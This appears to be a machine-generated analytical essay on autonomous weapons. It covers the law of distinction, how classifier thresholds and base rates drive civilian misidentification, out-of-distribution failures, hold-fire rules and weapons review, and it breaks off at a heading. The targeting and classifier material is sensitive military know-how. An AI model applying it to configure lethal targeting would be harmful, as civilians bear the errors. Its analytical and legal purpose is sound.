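# How the Timing of Human Guidance Affects Target Discrimination by Autonomous Weapons

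## What it means for a weapon to tell combatants from civilians

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Most navies have used such systems for decades to shoot down incoming missiles. Newer ones search an area of land or sea for vehicles, ships or radars, and may also come across people and objects that the law of war protects. A weapon's discrimination is how well it and the people who guide it distinguish lawful targets from everything else. People can guide the weapon when they design it, when they prepare it for launch, or while it is on its way to a target.

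### Whom and what an attacker may strike

The governing legal rule is the principle of distinction. Its main written source is the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes as *Additional Protocol I of 1977*. Article 48 requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian objects and military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. Article 51 forbids directing attacks at civilians. It also forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those not directed at a specific military objective and those using a weapon that cannot be directed at one.

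Combatants are mainly the members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical staff and chaplains. The Protocol defines civilians as everyone outside the armed forces and a few similar groups. Article 50(1) adds that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian.

People can gain and lose protection. Under Article 51(3), civilians are protected "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", so a civilian who fires on a patrol is a lawful target while doing so. Enemy soldiers gain protection under Article 41 when they are *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, because they are in the other side's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are too badly hurt or ill to defend themselves. They must also refrain from hostile acts and from trying to escape. The protection extends to anyone whom the attacker should, in the circumstances, recognise as out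 of the fight, so an attacker who honestly fails to recognise this may still break the rule.

Article 52 sets a separate test for objects. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying or capturing it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank qualifies by its nature. A hotel may qualify while enemy troops are staying in it, but not after they leave. If there is doubt about whether a house, school or place of worship is being used for military purposes, attackers must presume that it is not.

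An attack on a lawful target may go ahead even if the attacker foresees civilian deaths, but only under two conditions. The attacker must take feasible precautions, including verifying the target as Article 57 requires, and the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The second condition is the rule of proportionality.

Telling combatants from civilians depends largely on the target's status at the moment of the strike. A soldier can surrender in seconds and a truck can go back to its civilian owner overnight, so guidance that was correct when someone gave it may be wrong when the weapon hits.

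### Recognising an object, a status and an act

Sensors detect heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, but none measures civilian status. Designers therefore have to rely on proxy features, which are measurable features that stand in for a legal category. For example, a vehicle's outline can stand in for its military status. Some legal categories have good proxies, but others have hardly any.

Nathan G. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, defends autonomous weapons against the charge that they cannot respect distinction. He starts with the easy case of fighting between regular armies, much of which is directed at equipment. Telling a tank or a fighter jet from a civilian object is largely a matter of object recognition. The ICRC wants a treaty that would restrict these weapons, but it accepts part of this argument. Its position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems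 and International Humanitarian Law*, gives the example of an enemy submarine, whose signature a merchant ship is unlikely to match. The paper contrasts this with a weapon meant for utility trucks that soldiers have taken over. Fleeing civilians drive similar trucks, and even flawless recognition of trucks would not help, because the legal difference lies in how people are using them. Wood notes that Russia and Ukraine have both used civilian vehicles for supply, medical evacuation and assaults.

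Recognising a person's status is harder. A wounded soldier still wears his uniform, and his outline may show little about whether he can still fight. There is also no single agreed way to surrender. According to the ICRC, Belgium and France are among the states that read a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States read it as a wish to negotiate. The paper also points out that a soldier who lays down his rifle and raises his hands may produce much the same sensor readings as one about to shoulder his.

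Wood has two replies. On surrender, he observes that Article 41 protects a person who *clearly* expresses the intention, so nobody has to guess at it, and he holds that machines can reliably recognise the standard gestures. That is a fair reading of the text, but this reply does not cover an unconscious man, who cannot signal. For that case, Wood relies on the principle that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. The law does not hold a pilot strafing a trench to the same standard as an infantryman clearing it, because the pilot cannot see and hear who is badly hurt, as the infantryman can. This principle is awkward to apply to autonomous weapons, since the information available depends on the sensors that somebody chose to send. Wood partly meets the difficulty by accepting that a weapon with poor sensors will be unfit for some missions.

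Conduct is the hardest thing to judge. Wood lists several acts that can amount to direct participation in hostilities but are hard to detect: acting as a lookout, calling in mortar fire by phone, carrying supplies to fighters and laying improvised bombs. A lookout, for example, may appear only to be standing on a corner with a telephone. Sometimes the visible act is identical and only the motive differs. In the ICRC's example, a civilian who steals weapons from a military base for personal gain keeps his protection, while one who steals them to help the enemy loses it for as long as he is taking part.

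Wood proposes programming the weapon to treat all such people as civilians until there is conclusive evidence otherwise, and to rely only on clearer signs, such as a person aiming a weapon at friendly troops. This would reduce false positives (protected people or objects that the weapon wrongly classifies as targets), but it would also let many real lookouts escape attack. The approach seems right but limited, because it means accepting that much hostile conduct has no usable proxy.

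Uniforms matter so much because they let an observer judge a person's status by clothing. Article 44(3) obliges combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and while preparing one. Where the nature of the fighting makes that impossible, a fighter keeps combatant status only by carrying arms openly during the engagement and while visible to the enemy beforehand. In irregular war, clothing and visible weapons are unreliable signs of status, because fighters dress as civilians and, in a collapsing state, civilians may carry rifles for their own safety. Human soldiers face the same problem, as Wood stresses, and often have to hold their fire until someone commits a hostile act.

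### What makes a weapon autonomous

States negotiating over autonomous weapons have never agreed on how to define them, but the main proposed definitions are similar. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the US definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator input, even if an operator can override it. The ICRC adds that the activated weapon strikes when sensor readings from its surroundings match a target profile, the stored description of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A landmine fits the ICRC's description, which does not require artificial intelligence.

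With a remotely piloted drone, by contrast, a person who may be thousands of kilometres away watches a screen, picks a particular target and fires. A missile fired at a chosen target also falls outside the definition, even if it steers itself and nobody can recall it. The ICRC excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigating or in locking on to a target that someone has already picked. A decision-support system, which is software that recommends or ranks targets for people, differs from both because it applies no force. Its errors can still kill, but only if a person acts on them.

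These distinctions depend on how a weapon is used as much as on the machine itself. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, an American drone that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Its maker's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each engagement, which puts it in the Pentagon's semi-autonomous class. The status of the Turkish Kargu-2 also depends on how it was used. A 2021 United Nations report described its use in Libya against convoys and retreating fighters without a data link to an operator. Some analysts concluded that it had acted autonomously, but the manufacturer disputes this.

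### One munition from factory to impact

A loitering munition is a weapon that circles an area looking for a target and then dives into it. For a hypothetical one designed to attack tanks, engineers gather the images used to train its software, write its target profile, and set the confidence threshold, which is the minimum confidence score a match must reach before the munition strikes. These choices are design-time guidance, meaning human decisions built into the weapon before it reaches a user. They apply to every mission, and the engineers make them without knowing where, when or against whom anyone will use the munition.

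A year later, a crew receives orders to stop an armoured column. It sets the munition to look for tanks and ignore trucks, draws a boundary around one valley and limits the search to forty minutes. Pre-launch guidance consists of choices like these, which people make for a particular mission before activating the weapon. The crew knows far more than the engineers did. It has last night's reconnaissance and may know that refugees use the valley road, but it does not know which vehicle the munition will find.

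In-flight guidance is any human input between activation and impact. If the munition sends back video, an operator may confirm a strike, redirect the munition or abort. This is the only stage at which a person can look at the object the munition is about to hit.

The boundary between the last two stages is activation, which the ICRC defines as the point after which the system needs no further human intervention to select and engage. For a munition that starts searching by itself when it reaches the valley, that point is the launch. If a person must switch the search on over the valley, activation happens in the air, and the choices that go with it count as pre-launch guidance although they are made after launch. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, found that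 states had yet to settle whether an attack legally begins when people program the weapon, when they activate it, or when it arrives and starts to search.

Under these definitions, a munition that cannot strike until an operator confirms the target is not an autonomous weapon, but it becomes one if the crew switches off the confirmation step. In-flight guidance thus ranges from input the weapon requires to an override that operators may never use.

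### Cases on the border

Suppose the manufacturer sends out new software between two missions, with a revised profile that covers a new model of tank. The update comes long after the design stage, but it applies to every later flight and the manufacturer writes it without knowing about any particular one, so it is best to treat the updated munition as a newly designed weapon. American policy takes a similar approach. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires a fresh senior review, once before formal development and again before fielding, for a version of an approved autonomous weapon whose algorithms, intended targets or intended surroundings differ substantially from what officials approved. The White House has since ordered a review of the directive. By contrast, if the crew adjusts a setting overnight because of what scouts saw in the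 valley that evening, the adjustment serves one mission and is therefore pre-launch guidance.

A target list loaded before launch is pre-launch guidance however early it is loaded, but what the list contains makes a larger difference. If it names particular objects, such as one bridge and one parked launcher, people have chosen the targets and the munition flies to them. If it names types of object, the munition selects the targets. What the Pentagon calls a "specific target group" falls between the two. In an example from Just Security, scouts report a formation of tanks, and a brigade launches a swarm of drones against it. Twenty minutes after the sighting, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may now hunt for single tanks thought to have belonged to the formation, because the commander approved a group that no longer exists as a group, and the American definition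 does not say how tightly bounded such a group must be.

An operator could solve this by sending new instructions, which would be in-flight guidance. But Boulanin and colleagues point out that changing the target profile partway through an attack may end that attack and start a new one, which presumably needs a new legal assessment.

A human who watches the video but cannot intervene gives no in-flight guidance. The American definition of an autonomous weapon goes further and includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Someone who only watches may still learn something useful, such as that the munition keeps turning towards farm machinery, but that knowledge can only shape the settings for the next mission or the next version of the software.

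### Why the users count as much as the weapon

How well a munition discriminates depends partly on where a person chooses to use it. Suppose its software accepts 95 of every 100 tanks as targets and mistakenly accepts 2 of every 100 farm vehicles. Over a desert with 20 tanks and no farms, it will accept about 19 tanks and nothing else. Over farmland with 20 tanks and 500 farm vehicles, the same munition, with the same software, will accept about 19 tanks and 10 farm vehicles, so roughly a third of the targets it accepts will be civilian.

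Both sides of the debate accept that a weapon can be lawful in itself and still be used unlawfully. Wood applies this to anti-tank weapons that may mistake construction vehicles for armour. The ICRC holds that activating a weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it. It also insists that careful use cannot make some weapons lawful, above all those whose behaviour the user cannot understand or predict, and it includes systems that go on learning after activation. Article 51 supports that limit because it covers weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.

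Good discrimination and compliance with distinction can still occur separately, as another of Wood's examples shows. An enemy command centre in a city usually has five to ten civilians working in it. A guided bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone that recognises uniforms and rifles would kill the soldiers and, by mistake, three to five of the civilians, perhaps after identifying a mop as a rifle. The drone discriminates better than the bomb, but it singles out civilians, which the bomb does not. Wood sees no breach of distinction. Wood's reasons are that the attacker directs either weapon at the command centre, and that a machine cannot attack anybody because it only executes a process.

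The ICRC, by contrast, treats each occasion on which the weapon selects and engages a specific person or object as a separate attack, which began when a human activated the weapon and must itself comply with the law. On that view, the cleaner with the mop is the object of an attack. Wood's reasoning is most persuasive where there is a building to aim at. It applies poorly to a munition circling a valley, where the only objectives are the things the munition selects.

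Neither view makes the weapon itself legally responsible. Wood writes that law "imposes obligations on belligerents, not their equipment", and the ICRC agrees that commanders and combatants must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to a machine process. In 2019, a group of government experts meeting under a United Nations weapons convention adopted the same principle, that accountability cannot pass to machines. Boulanin and colleagues caution that this principle establishes who is responsible but not how far those people may rely on the machine's output. Some states treat that as a technical question that depends on what the weapon can reliably do in a given setting. Others hold that humans must make the judgements about distinction and proportionality, however good the technology becomes.

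## Guidance at the design stage: training data, target profiles and thresholds

Engineers choose an autonomous weapon's training images, target profile and confidence threshold, and specify when it must hold its fire. Together, these choices determine most of what the weapon will treat as a target. A crew can narrow them for a particular mission but can rarely correct flaws in them. For instance, a crew can set a munition to ignore trucks only if the munition's software can recognise a truck.

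### From labelled images to a target profile

A simple profile needs no training data. The designer of an anti-vehicle mine picks a weight, and anything heavier sets off the mine. Recognising a vehicle from the air is too complicated for such a rule, so designers usually use machine learning. They collect large numbers of images from the kind of sensor the weapon will carry, people label what each image shows, and a training program adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. The software can then score a new image against each label used in training. The target profile specifies which labels count as targets, and it may add conditions such as heat, speed or direction of travel.

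Choosing labels already involves judging what is military. For more than 25 years, researchers have tested vehicle recognition on MSTAR, a public set of images made with synthetic aperture radar, which can image the ground in any weather, day or night. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) describes the ten vehicle types in MSTAR as military, but they include the D7 bulldozer and the ZIL-131 truck, which civilians also use. Software trained on these labels can learn to identify a bulldozer, but the labels don't record whether a given bulldozer is doing military or civilian work.

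According to the ICRC, a weapon's reliability in selecting and striking targets depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor picks up the information the profile needs, whether the software triggers the strike correctly, and whether the strike lands where it should. Engineers can measure the performance of the sensor, the software and the strike on a test range. Whether the profile fits the legal definition is a legal question, which engineers partly answer when they choose the training labels.

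### Where to set the threshold

A score of 0.9 for "tank" means that the image resembles the tanks in the training data much more than it resembles the other objects in that data. It does not mean that there is a 90% chance that the object is a tank, let alone a lawful target. Raising the confidence threshold removes some false positives but also makes the weapon miss more real targets. As long as some civilian objects score higher than some military ones, no threshold avoids both errors.

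Suppose a classifier has the same error rates as the munition over farmland, flagging 95% of military vehicles and 2% of civilian ones, in an area with 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles. On average it correctly flags 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 military vehicles and wrongly flags 0.02 × 500 = 10 civilian ones, so about half of the vehicles it flags are civilian. The share is this high despite the 2% error rate because civilian vehicles outnumber military ones by fifty to one. In general, if a classifier flags a share *h* of *M* military vehicles and a share *f* of *C* civilian vehicles, the civilian share of its flags is *fC* / (*hM* + *fC*).

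The next table keeps the same area and moves the threshold. The percentages are again invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Military vehicles missed | Civilian share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 8% | 9.9 | 40 | 0.1 | 80% |
| Medium | 95% | 2% | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 | 51% |
| High | 80% | 0.4% | 8 | 2 | 2 | 20% |
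| Very high | 50% | 0.05% | 5 | 0.25 | 5 | 5% |

At the very high threshold, the classifier wrongly flags one civilian vehicle in every four missions of this kind, but it misses half the military vehicles. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do. A ship's missile defence can use a low threshold, because a missed missile may sink the ship and few civilian objects fly like missiles. A weapon searching for vehicles near a town would put many civilians in danger at the same threshold.

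The law presumes civilian status in case of doubt, but it does not specify how much doubt triggers this presumption. Engineers who set a threshold therefore turn a legal judgement into a number without knowing how many civilians will be near the weapon.

### What a proxy feature leaves out

A high score means only that an object has the features the designers chose. Those features vary widely in how well they correspond to the legal category.

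A tractor and an armoured personnel carrier can look alike in a distant thermal image because both are large, slow and hot at the engine. Engineers can reduce this confusion with a sharper sensor or more images of tractors in the training data. But even perfect recognition of tractors would not establish whether a particular one is a military target, because a tractor, like a truck that soldiers have taken over, may be hauling shells to a gun battery.

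A broom and a rifle are both long, thin objects that people carry in their hands or over a shoulder, and from a drone each may cover only a few pixels. A better camera would help here too, but recognising a rifle is weaker evidence of a valid target than recognising a tank. The British group Article 36 argued in *Targeting people* (2019) that detecting a firearm would not be enough to make the person handling it a valid target, even when combined with data on clothing, gestures, height and location.

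In irregular war, a fighter and an armed farmer may both wear ordinary clothes and carry rifles, so an image may not show which is which, even if it comes from a better camera. A person labelling such an image would have to guess, and the software would learn to reproduce the guess. Adding more images labelled in the same way would not fix this.

Human drone operators made the same mistake in "signature strikes", when they attacked groups of men whose identities they did not know, because the men showed characteristics that the operators associated with terrorism. Article 36 cites criticism that these categories did not match the legal ones and weakened the protection of civilian men of "military age" in particular. A designer who wrote such characteristics into a target profile would repeat the error on every mission.

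The ICRC concludes that nobody can reduce a person's legal status to numerical values in a profile. It wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people, and to limit other autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. Wood's proposal to treat doubtful cases as civilian would also spare the armed farmer.

Even a target profile that matched the law perfectly might be too permissive. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Devitt, 2021) retells a story from Paul Scharre, an American writer and former soldier. A little girl herding goats in Afghanistan circled his sniper team and reported its position to the Taliban by radio. The soldiers did not shoot her, although the law might have allowed a weapon to do so. Designers who wanted a weapon to hold fire in such a case would have to anticipate it and write a rule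 stricter than the law.

### When the battlefield differs from the training data

Training rewards software for using anything in the images that separates one label from another. If every tank in the collection stands on sand and every bus on tarmac, the software can label them correctly by recognising sand. It will then mistake a bus on sand for a tank.

Shaya tested how far radar software relies on such shortcuts by removing the vehicles from the images. On the original MSTAR images, the network named 99.1% of the vehicles correctly. A network trained and tested on images with the centre blanked out, leaving only a thin frame of ground, still got 73.3% right, when guessing would have given 10%. Devitt gives a human parallel, in which a soldier takes someone for a civilian because Médecins Sans Frontières is treating them. The soldier may be right, but only by luck, since the organisation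 treats fighters too.

A network that relies on the background loses accuracy when the background changes. Shaya trained a network on radar images of 40 types of civilian vehicle on sandstone and bare soil, then tested it on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. Accuracy was 96.8% on the training scenes and 22.8% on the new ones. Hiding everything except the vehicle raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background had caused some of the errors. But most of the loss remained, which suggests that the vehicles themselves also appeared different in radar images of the new scenes. A network that other researchers had pretrained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%.

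The angle of view also matters. When the radar's downward angle differed by 15 degrees from the nearest one in the training data, average accuracy was 57%. With a 45-degree difference, it was 26%. The software had to choose among 40 models of car, bus and truck, which is harder than telling a tank from a car, and the tests did not cover military status. The results therefore cannot be used to estimate how often a weapon would hit the wrong vehicle. They do show that software that scores nearly 97% in one set of conditions can perform very poorly in slightly different ones.

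Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with ordinary cameras in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*. The team, from European research institutes and defence companies, tested eight families of publicly available detectors, trained mainly on everyday images, on 80 new videos of people and vehicles, including tanks. The videos were recorded at a military site in France and near Kongsberg in Norway, partly in snow and rain. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3% out of a possible 100%. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On small objects seen from the air, no detector exceeded 10% on a stricter version of the measure.

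Liezenga and colleagues retrained the best detector on drone footage of Chinese cities, but this did not solve the problem. Its score on aerial video rose from 18.7% to 25.8%, while its score on video filmed from the ground fell from 29.7% to 21.9%. Some of the errors would hardly matter in combat, such as leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box drawn around it. But the test was easier than distinction in one respect, because the team merged civilian and military vehicles into a single class. The team concludes that developers still need training images from the military setting. Armed forces have more of these than public researchers do, so their systems probably perform better, but outsiders can rarely check.

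An enemy can also deliberately alter the data a weapon receives by painting, covering or disguising its vehicles and feeding false signals to sensors. For this reason, the ICRC considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. Older systems partly avoided the problem by working in narrow settings, such as the air around a warship. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from an American policy group, calls the spread of machine learning into a wider range of settings a more urgent issue than autonomy itself.

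### Rules for holding fire

Designers can program a weapon to do nothing when conditions are unfamiliar. The simplest method is to set a confidence threshold and hope that unfamiliar objects score below it. This sometimes works. *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification* (2026) describes software that gives no answer when its confidence is too low. On unfamiliar roadside images, the share of minivans left unclassified, which is the safe outcome for a weapon, rose from 2.4% to 25.0%, while misclassifications increased much less.

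Shaya's radar results are less encouraging. In one experiment, the network was trained on images of most vehicle types at the test angle, but it saw a few types only at an angle 45 degrees away. It recognised 9% of the test images of those few types and mislabelled 89.5% as types it had seen at the test angle. Shaya warns that such a gap in the training data produces a confident wrong answer. But the network could not answer "unknown", so the experiment does not show how many of these errors a good threshold would have caught.

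A second method is to measure directly how far a new image lies from the training data. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tried this with several separately trained copies of a radar classifier. On the same 1,345 images, one copy marked about 48% as outliers and another marked 92%. A hold-fire rule based on this measure could behave very differently after routine retraining, even if the classifier's accuracy stayed the same.

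Rules are more dependable when they use facts the weapon can measure without interpreting an image. Shaya suggests comparing the radar's viewing angle, which is always known, with the angles in the training data, and passing the image to a human analyst if the gap is large. Devitt gives the example of a drone that normally relies on its own camera, a human operator and outside intelligence to identify a target. If it loses contact and has only the camera left, it may have to withdraw. Where no analyst can answer in time, holding fire is the only safe instruction. However, unfamiliar conditions are common in war, and a weapon that always holds fire in them may seldom be useful.

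### Arkin's proposal to build in the law

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin took hold-fire rules much further. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component between the part of the machine that proposes a strike and the part that fires. It would check each proposed strike against rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and block any that broke a rule. Arkin argued that soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge, and that a machine has none of these motives. A machine also has no life to protect, he argued, so its designers can make it wait where a frightened soldier would shoot. He thought such machines might one day obey the law better than people do, though he did not promise that they would obey it perfectly.

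This is the most ambitious version of design-time guidance, and part of it is plausible. Software can reliably block strikes inside the mapped boundary of a hospital. Rules whose terms the software has to interpret are harder to enforce. A rule against attacking civilians blocks a strike only if the software has already identified the target as a civilian. In the illustrative example above, all ten falsely flagged vehicles would pass the governor because the classifier has labelled them as military.

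Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist who has campaigned against autonomous weapons, objects to the whole approach. He and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue, in Devitt's summary, that machines cannot follow the reasoning about necessity, distinction and proportionality that international law requires, and that they do not adapt when morally relevant facts change. Article 36 calls the ethical governor an "imaginary techno-fix" and argues that applying law differs from computing an answer because legal standards require value judgements about particular circumstances.

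Devitt is more open to the idea. A missile that could abort because a child had walked into the target building would prevent a death that ordinary missiles cause, and Devitt thinks machines may come to reason through many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster than people. The missile example does not refute Sharkey, because a rule that only cancels strikes requires much less of a machine than one that authorises them. Wrongly detecting a child loses the attacker a missile, while wrongly detecting a combatant may kill someone. Arkin's governor looks most defensible as an additional check on strikes against targets that people have chosen, and weakest as a reason to let the machine choose the targets.

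### Cummings's case for certification

Mary Cummings, an American robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, relies on testing rather than on coded law. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), in Technology and Society, she rejects the demand for "meaningful human control", a contested standard for how much human influence over the use of force is enough. She finds the term too vague and thinks people often perform worst at the moment of attack, when they have too little time and too much information. Her main example is from northern Iraq in 1994, when American fighter pilots mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board.

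Cummings proposes "meaningful human certification" instead, at two levels. A senior decision-maker certifies that a target is legitimate and under what conditions. This guidance usually comes before launch. Designers must also show through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage such targets better than people could in similar circumstances. She argues that if a weapon ever met that standard against moving targets, armed forces would have a duty to use it. She would also end the indemnity that protects American arms manufacturers after battlefield accidents.

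Few weapons met Cummings's own standard in 2019. She accepted the Tomahawk cruise missile for fixed, well-mapped targets, but judged that systems relying on machine learning to recognise objects did not qualify. One of her examples was software that recognised a school bus on its wheels but not on its side. Vehicles lie on their sides more often on battlefields than on roads.

Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI*, renews the argument with evidence from self-driving cars in California in 2023. In half of the crashes, another vehicle rear-ended the self-driving car after it braked suddenly, possibly for an obstacle that did not exist. In another third, the car responded badly to another road user's unexpected behavior. Developers had not anticipated either problem and discovered both only on real roads. Cummings concludes that simulation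 alone cannot show that a weapon is safe and calls for physical test ranges. She also reports that the US government has cut its AI testing workforce significantly.

Cummings prefers testing to a general ban on AI in weapons, but in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025) she asks for a moratorium on using generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, to control weapons until developers can predict when it will fabricate answers. Many of the failure rates she cites come from GPT-4, which current models far surpass. Her demand that errors be predictable does not depend on those figures, because a model that rarely errs can still err without warning.

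Cummings's argument is stronger as a criticism of last-second human control than as a case for certification. In another of her examples, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because analysts using faulty maps had supplied the wrong coordinates. The guidance system took the bomb to those coordinates, so no test of the bomb would have revealed the mistake. Cummings also acknowledges that engineers do not know how to test learning-based systems for all their possible errors, so there is no method for applying her standard to them. And a weapon that outperforms humans on average could still do worse than they do in a particular setting, such as farmland at harvest time.

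Article 36 sees another techno-fix in the promise that weapons will be acceptable once they can reliably distinguish civilians. That seems too dismissive, because a tested weapon is better than an untested one. But certification can show only how a weapon performs under test conditions, and someone still has to judge whether the battlefield resembles them.

### The Article 36 review and the limits of testing

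Article 36 of Additional Protocol I is the nearest thing to certification in existing law. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, and no international body checks the result. The reviewers ask, among other things, whether a specific treaty bans the weapon, whether a user can direct it at a specific military objective, and whether its effects can be limited as the law requires.

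According to the ICRC, reviewers must be satisfied that the weapon is lawful in its normal or expected use. For an autonomous weapon, this means they must understand and predict how it will behave against its intended targets and surroundings. They may also identify restrictions on its use, for example by clearing it for use against warships at sea but not against vehicles in towns.

Even a well-designed test gives reviewers limited statistical evidence. Suppose testers show a classifier 150 civilian vehicles and it flags none as targets. Its true error rate could still be as high as 2%, because a classifier with that rate would pass the test about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without an error show with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 0.1%, testers would need about 3,000 civilian vehicles and no errors.

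The trials must also be independent and representative. Thousands of images of the same few vehicles do not count as thousands of trials, and Shaya notes that radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are nearly duplicates. Trials in a desert would not establish the error rate in a town, however many were run. CNAS (2025), an American defence think tank, adds that technical measures of performance may not correspond directly to performance in operations.

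These limits affect the weapon's users, who must have reasonable certainty about its effects in an attack, according to *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020). A commander cannot measure an error rate in the field, so much of that certainty has to come from the designers' tests. There is no agreed international standard for such tests, although experts from the United States, China and elsewhere discussed model practices for nearly two years in an unofficial dialogue (CNAS, 2024).

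### When a system keeps learning after approval

A review covers the version of the weapon that reviewers examined. If later software changes affect how the weapon selects or engages targets, the ICRC holds that the state must carry out a new review. This is manageable when developers collect mission data, retrain the software at home and release a new version, because reviewers can test that version before anyone uses it. They need to repeat the old tests as well as run new ones, since training that improves recognition of a new tank may also make the software flag more tractors as targets.

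If a weapon keeps learning during its missions, its behaviour may depend on what it has encountered, so two munitions of the same model could come to treat the same truck differently. The test results would not exactly describe either one. Reviewers could in principle approve the learning process along with firm limits on what it may change, but they would then have to predict every version it could produce. Because of this unpredictability, the ICRC counts these systems among the weapons that careful use cannot make lawful.

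Developers can avoid this by freezing the software before each mission, though frozen software becomes outdated as the enemy changes its vehicles and camouflage. Frequent updates keep the software current but leave reviewers less time to repeat the tests.

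## Guidance before launch: target type, area and time limit

The crew that launches a munition can change how often it hits the wrong thing, even after engineers have frozen its software. The classifier in the earlier example flags 2% of the civilian vehicles it scans, and no mission setting makes it better at telling a tractor from a tank. But the crew largely decides how many civilian vehicles the munition will scan, which flags it may act on and how many times it may strike.

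### What a crew can set

The search area usually makes the biggest difference. With 10 military and 500 civilian vehicles in the area, about half of the vehicles the classifier flagged were civilian. Suppose the crew redraws the boundary to leave out a nearby town and enclose only the stretch of valley where the enemy column has stopped. Scouts count 10 military and 20 civilian vehicles there. On average, the same classifier flags 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 military vehicles and 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 civilian ones, so about 96% of the vehicles it flags are military. A boundary helps only while the munition can determine its own position, and an enemy can make that difficult by jamming satellite navigation.

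The crew can also narrow the target type, because some types of military vehicle resemble civilian vehicles more closely than others do. Suppose four of the ten military vehicles are trucks, and civilian trucks account for three in every four false flags. If the crew tells the munition to ignore trucks, it will flag 5.7 military vehicles and 0.1 civilian ones on average, and the military share of its flags will rise to 98%. This gain is small given that the munition will miss nearly four more lawful targets. Over the larger area with 500 civilian vehicles, the same setting would raise the military share from about half to about 70%, and the crew might decide that this gain justifies missing those targets.

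A limit on the number of strikes caps the total harm without making any single strike more accurate. If the crew allows only three strikes in the small area, it should expect to hit 0.12 civilian vehicles instead of 0.4, but each strike still has a 4% chance of hitting one. Wood mentions another use for such a limit in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. Article 40 of the Protocol forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. Wood infers that a weapon aimed at people must either have some minimal ability to recognise the wounded or operate in a way that spares them by default. A limit of one strike can help with the second, because the weapon cannot strike again at soldiers it has wounded.

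A time limit stops the munition from searching long after the valley has changed. Without one, a munition that can land and wait becomes something like a landmine. The crew must also decide what the munition does if time runs out before it finds a target. Some munitions can fly home or land where friendly troops can collect them. Others have to crash or blow themselves up, preferably over empty ground. A crew that chooses a crash accepts the risk that a farmer or a child may later find a live warhead.

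### How pre-launch information goes stale

The 96% figure is accurate only while the scouts' count is. If refugees start driving into the valley at one vehicle a minute, there will be 40 civilian vehicles after 20 minutes, and the military share of the flags will have fallen to 92%. After an hour there will be 80, and the share will be about 86%. The column may also move while the refugees arrive.

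| Situation in the valley | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Military share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the scouts counted | 10 | 20 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 96% |
| 60 civilian vehicles have arrived | 10 | 80 | 9.5 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Eight military vehicles have also left | 2 | 80 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 54% |
| The whole column has left | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1.6 | 0% |

The software and the settings are the same in every row. A crew that made a sensible choice based on the scouts' information could still send the munition into a valley where everything it flags is civilian.

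The table leaves out changes in how people use a vehicle. If soldiers abandon an army truck and a family drives away in it, the classifier will still flag the truck, and that would count as a correct flag in the table.

A time limit that starts at launch deals with only part of this problem. If the scouts' report is six hours old at launch, a forty-minute search will rely on information up to six hours and forty minutes old. Counting from the last observation would be safer, because a crew that launches late would have less time to search, and a crew with very old information could not launch until someone looked again.

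### The school at Minab

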